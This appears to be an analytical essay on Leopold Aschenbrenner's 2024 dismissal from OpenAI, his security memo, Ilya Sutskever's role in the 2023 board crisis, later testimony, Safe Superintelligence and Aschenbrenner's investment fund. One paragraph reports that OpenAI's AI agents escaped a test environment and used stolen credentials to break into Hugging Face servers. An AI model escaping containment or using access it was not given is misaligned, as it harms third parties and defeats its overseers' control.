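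According to the version in The Star, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach" and alluded to the breach in his interview with Patel. The order is correct, but that doesn't mean the breach prompted him to send the memo. He told Patel that the incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he was already working at OpenAI by then. If the company was right that it had dealt with the forum breach before he joined, he must have been describing a different incident to Patel.

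The date of his vesting cliff supports OpenAI on this point. Shares at American startups usually begin to vest after a year. If his did, and he had almost reached that date in April 2024, he joined no earlier than about April 2023.

According to a correction in a footnote to the transcript of Patel's interview, an item once linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the incident Aschenbrenner meant or the linked item, which may or may not have been the New York Times story.

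Most likely, there were two incidents, and the one Aschenbrenner had in mind has never become public. If so, he and OpenAI were not really contradicting each other, because OpenAI was answering a newspaper's questions about the forum breach, which he had not described in the interview.

### Whether Sutskever saw the memo

Sutskever belonged to every group that Aschenbrenner said had received the memo. He was a colleague, one of OpenAI's leaders and, until November 2023, a board member. But Aschenbrenner named no recipients to Patel, and neither the New York Times nor Fortune's long October 2025 profile named any. No known report says that Sutskever read the memo, supported it or objected to it.

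Aschenbrenner did not say in which month he wrote to the board. If it was after the November 2023 events, Sutskever was no longer a member. Sutskever praised Aschenbrenner's work when he came up for promotion, but that doesn't show what Sutskever thought of the memo.

The evidence about the forum breach is slightly better. If OpenAI told its whole board in early 2023, as Bourgeois's statement implies, Sutskever knew about it. His opinion of the company's response is unknown.

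### The accusation of carelessness

Former colleagues have since accused Aschenbrenner of being careless with information himself. Several researchers told Fortune that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had heard the remark directly. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through spokespeople. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false" and said that Aschenbrenner often discussed trends in AI based on public information.

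Two anonymous witnesses support the story, and both men who deny it would have reason to do so if it were true. A company's chip count is less valuable than the training methods that the essay argued most strongly for protecting. Even so, Aschenbrenner evidently knew that such figures were sensitive, since he said he had removed a reference to a future cluster from the brainstorming document.

Fortune reported that the alleged remark had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal, so it doesn't support OpenAI's charge of leaking, but it casts some doubt on his description of himself as careful with confidential material. A current OpenAI researcher also told the magazine that Aschenbrenner was willing to annoy "the higher-ups, to a degree I found alarming". Aschenbrenner himself had told Patel that he had "ruffled some feathers" over security. His manner may have made OpenAI less likely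 to give him a second warning, whatever it thought of the memo.

### OpenAI's security since then

By July 2024 OpenAI had created a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who also joined the company's board. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Nakasone's appointment suggests that OpenAI took espionage seriously by mid-2024, but it is not evidence that the company's defenses were adequate when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo.

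In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Aschenbrenner's memo was about a different risk, outsiders stealing from OpenAI, though in the essay he also wanted companies to keep powerful models on isolated computers.

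A case that autumn more closely resembled what he had warned about. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often discussed unpublished research and strategy there. Prosecutors accuse an engineer, a Saudi citizen who had joined the company in July 2025, of planting the device about two days before staff found it. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

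The engineer was not authorized to use the room, which had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

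Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the only charge is intercepting oral communications. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. The prosecutors objected that the defense had no basis for assuming their investigation was over. *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports both arguments and gives a January trial date. The judge who granted him bail on 24 November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

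If the charge is true, an employee got a microphone into one of the most sensitive rooms in the company, and the company found it within about two days. That would support Aschenbrenner's concern about insiders, but so far not his concern about foreign governments. It is also weak evidence of how well OpenAI protected itself three years earlier.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information; the researchers denied leaking to the press (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

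### Agreed, disputed and uncheckable claims

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns while at OpenAI, and that the company fired him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted him about the formal warning, the lawyer's questions or the offer of equity. Companies seldom discuss personnel matters in detail, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence for his account.

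Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal, how poor OpenAI's security was, and whether the brainstorming document contained anything confidential. His answer on the last point is persuasive about the dates but weaker about the rest of the line.

Outsiders cannot check what the human resources employee said, what reason OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner when it fired him, which incident alarmed him, or who on the board read the memo. Neither the memo nor the document is public. OpenAI presumably still has both, along with any written record of the warning, and releasing them would settle much of the argument.

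## What colleagues, reporters and later careers show about Sutskever's circle

When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, The Information called him an "ally of Sutskever" in its headline. The reporters repeated "ally" in the opening paragraph without attributing it to anyone, in a sentence that also mentioned Sutskever's part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. The word may mean only that Aschenbrenner worked on Sutskever's team and that Sutskever thought well of him, but a reader could easily conclude that he had sided with Sutskever against Altman.

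There is some evidence for the weaker meaning. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him, and that Sutskever had supported the promotion with a comment "something like, 'Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him.'" He was paraphrasing from memory while defending himself against a charge of leaking. If he remembered correctly, a senior manager rated a junior researcher's work very highly. Aschenbrenner also called Sutskever's departure "incredibly tragic for OpenAI", which fits the admiration in his dedication but isn't evidence of how Sutskever saw him.

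Colleagues say little about the two men's relationship. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that Aschenbrenner was a friend he had come to "know and respect" on the Superalignment team. He told Fortune that his proposal for watermarking ChatGPT's output had languished until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. Fortune spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances for its 2025 profile, and none of those it quoted described his relationship with Sutskever.

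One former employee first noticed Aschenbrenner when he gave a talk at a company-wide meeting previewing the themes of "Situational Awareness", so Sutskever may have heard them there too. A specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, said the essay crystallized what many researchers already felt. If they are right, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner could have reached similar views on the pace of AI without getting them from each other.

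### The November 2023 board events

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Sutskever voted to remove Altman, along with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. By Monday employees were circulating a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

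On the Monday after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever was among those threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman was back as chief executive within five days of his removal.

Sutskever later explained himself under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026, shortly before the jury rejected Musk's case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. According to Fortune (2026), he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

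In *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Wang (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying "I didn't want it to be destroyed", but connected the remark with his decision to remove Altman. The remark fits the letter better, because in the deposition Sutskever recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission, and Sutskever said he definitely disagreed at that point.

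Aschenbrenner did not sign, though he told Patel he was pressured to. He thought the two most senior people who refused were Leike and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The disagreement between Sutskever and his team was limited. By Monday morning Aschenbrenner also thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, and Leike wrote publicly that day that it should.

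Aschenbrenner said he objected to the letter because it did not call for an independent board. It did ask for two new lead independent directors, so he may have meant that this did not go far enough. Sutskever had signed the letter, so Aschenbrenner was not simply following him.

There is no sign that Aschenbrenner was involved in Altman's removal either. Sutskever testified that before he sent the directors his written case against Altman, he had probably shown it to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, but to nobody else at OpenAI. He could have talked to others about it without showing them the document. Still, he described a small and secretive effort, and nobody has publicly testified that Aschenbrenner took part. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Aschenbrenner what he had been doing during those days, which suggests that someone at the company wondered whether he was involved.

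Even the directors who voted together to fire Altman were not close. Sutskever said he had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. That October, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported removing her from the board. On the weekend after Altman's firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this, while the other directors were much more supportive.

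### What Sutskever held against Altman

Outsiders soon guessed that Sutskever was privately alarmed about AI. Musk said in late 2023 that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and that if he felt strongly enough to fire Altman, the world should know why (Fortune, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the conflict was between people who wanted resources for safety, like Sutskever, and people interested in profits, like Altman (Fortune, 2024).

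Sutskever's case against Altman was mostly about honesty and management. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

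One item did concern safety procedures. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about the safety board that reviewed new models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati later testified under oath about what seems to be the same episode. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the board's review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

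Murati's testimony matters because Sutskever had not checked the story. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Her testimony supports this charge, but Sutskever had presented the episode as an example of lying, not as a complaint about dangerous technology.

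Toner described the board's reasons in similar terms. In 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust". At the trial she said that it had no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight.

Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to AI safety in court. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and that building safe AGI was one such goal. On this view, a company cannot build AGI safely if its executives cannot trust what their chief executive tells them. This safety argument differs from Aschenbrenner's warnings about spies and stolen model weights. None of the examples that lawyers discussed with Sutskever in the published deposition involved foreign theft.

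His testimony deserves some weight because it went against his interests. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. His farewell message of May 2024 deserves less weight, because it expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders only six months after he had accused Altman of habitual lying. He said in the deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had become resigned about who would run AGI. He compared the choice to one between politicians and said that a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

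### Leike's resignation and the team's later careers

Leike was much more direct than Sutskever. In a series of posts on 17 May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. His list of neglected subjects began with security and also included monitoring, preparedness, alignment and confidentiality. His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

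Aschenbrenner made many of the same complaints to Patel. He said OpenAI's leaders called security their top priority but did not put it first when that required serious money or a trade-off. He also said he had pressed them to keep the company's public commitments. Leike's resignation shows that Aschenbrenner's other manager on the team also found OpenAI's security inadequate.

It is less clear how far Leike and Aschenbrenner agreed. Leike did not explain what he meant by security, and his posts did not mention China, espionage or a government takeover of AI. Aschenbrenner had also questioned whether OpenAI should build AGI infrastructure with "authoritarian dictatorships", a complaint about the national interest that Leike did not make. Their public statements suggest that both men thought OpenAI neglected long-term risks, but that only Aschenbrenner saw this in geopolitical terms.

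Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May 2024 to continue his alignment research. Kirchner, Burns and Izmailov, who had all worked on the weak-to-strong paper, also went there. If Sutskever's circle had been a tight faction, more of its best-known members might have followed him to his new company instead of joining the competitor he had not wanted OpenAI to merge with. But they may simply have preferred an established laboratory with large models to study, and Anthropic was hiring before Sutskever had announced what he would do next.

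### Safe Superintelligence and its link to Aschenbrenner's fund

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 with co-founders Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The Information noted that month that the founders had no plans for commercial products and would not name their investors. Gross told Bloomberg that of all the problems they faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them".

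The clearest sign that Sutskever cared about security is SSI's founding statement, in which he and his co-founders wrote that their business model would protect "safety, security, and progress" from short-term commercial pressure. SSI's reported practices fit this. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering its offices, and that the company discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn.

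Aschenbrenner would presumably approve of these habits, but they don't show that Sutskever was worried about foreign governments. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain them, as well as his reticence with Patel.

Gross is the most concrete connection between the two men's later ventures. In early June 2024, Patel named him as one of four anchor investors in Aschenbrenner's new investment firm, Situational Awareness LP. The others were Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. SSI launched about two weeks later. Friedman was also connected to both firms, since NFDG, the investment partnership he ran with Gross, took part in SSI's $1 billion funding round in September 2024.

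Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025 and went to Meta, where Friedman also took a job. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy became president. No other tie between SSI and the fund is publicly known. Gross and Friedman backed many AI companies, so their investments show only that Sutskever and Aschenbrenner had ties to the same small circle of investors, not that Sutskever was involved in the fund or that Gross passed ideas between the two men.

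The two ventures soon had little in common. According to Roytburg (2026) in Fortune, Aschenbrenner's fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and peaked at $45 billion, but in July 2026 its heavily leveraged bets on AI stocks collapsed and it sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel. Dina reported that the fund lost 67% that month but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. It kept a large stake in Anthropic, where Leike works.

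### The dispute over racing China

The essay and the fund divided the people who might have been expected to support Aschenbrenner. Many AI safety researchers felt he had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some people who worry about extinction from AI "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher said many agreed with his arguments but disapproved of "stoking the U.S.-China race". A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, objected that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling.

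These critics are anonymous, and Fortune did not say whether any had worked with Sutskever. But several came from OpenAI, so it is hard to treat the essay's politics as the common view of the company's safety researchers.

Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that he is trying to influence events. Douglas described the fund as a "theory of change" in which Aschenbrenner gains a credible voice in finance by betting money on his forecasts. Other safety researchers agreed with most of his predictions and thought it useful to spread them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he sold out, but it doesn't address the worry about a race. He responds to that worry in the essay, where he argues that China will compete anyway and that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety. His critics doubt that a country can build such a lead without making its rival move faster. Who is right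 depends on what China would have done without the American push, which nobody can observe.

Some readers who admired Aschenbrenner shared the critics' concern. Aaronson called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read", but told Fortune that officials who want to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use it, even if Aschenbrenner did not agree with them. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, thezvi praised his "great courage" but called him "dangerously wrong" about alignment. He thought Aschenbrenner's optimism could lead him to support measures that would backfire, and worried that the new fund might make the situation worse.
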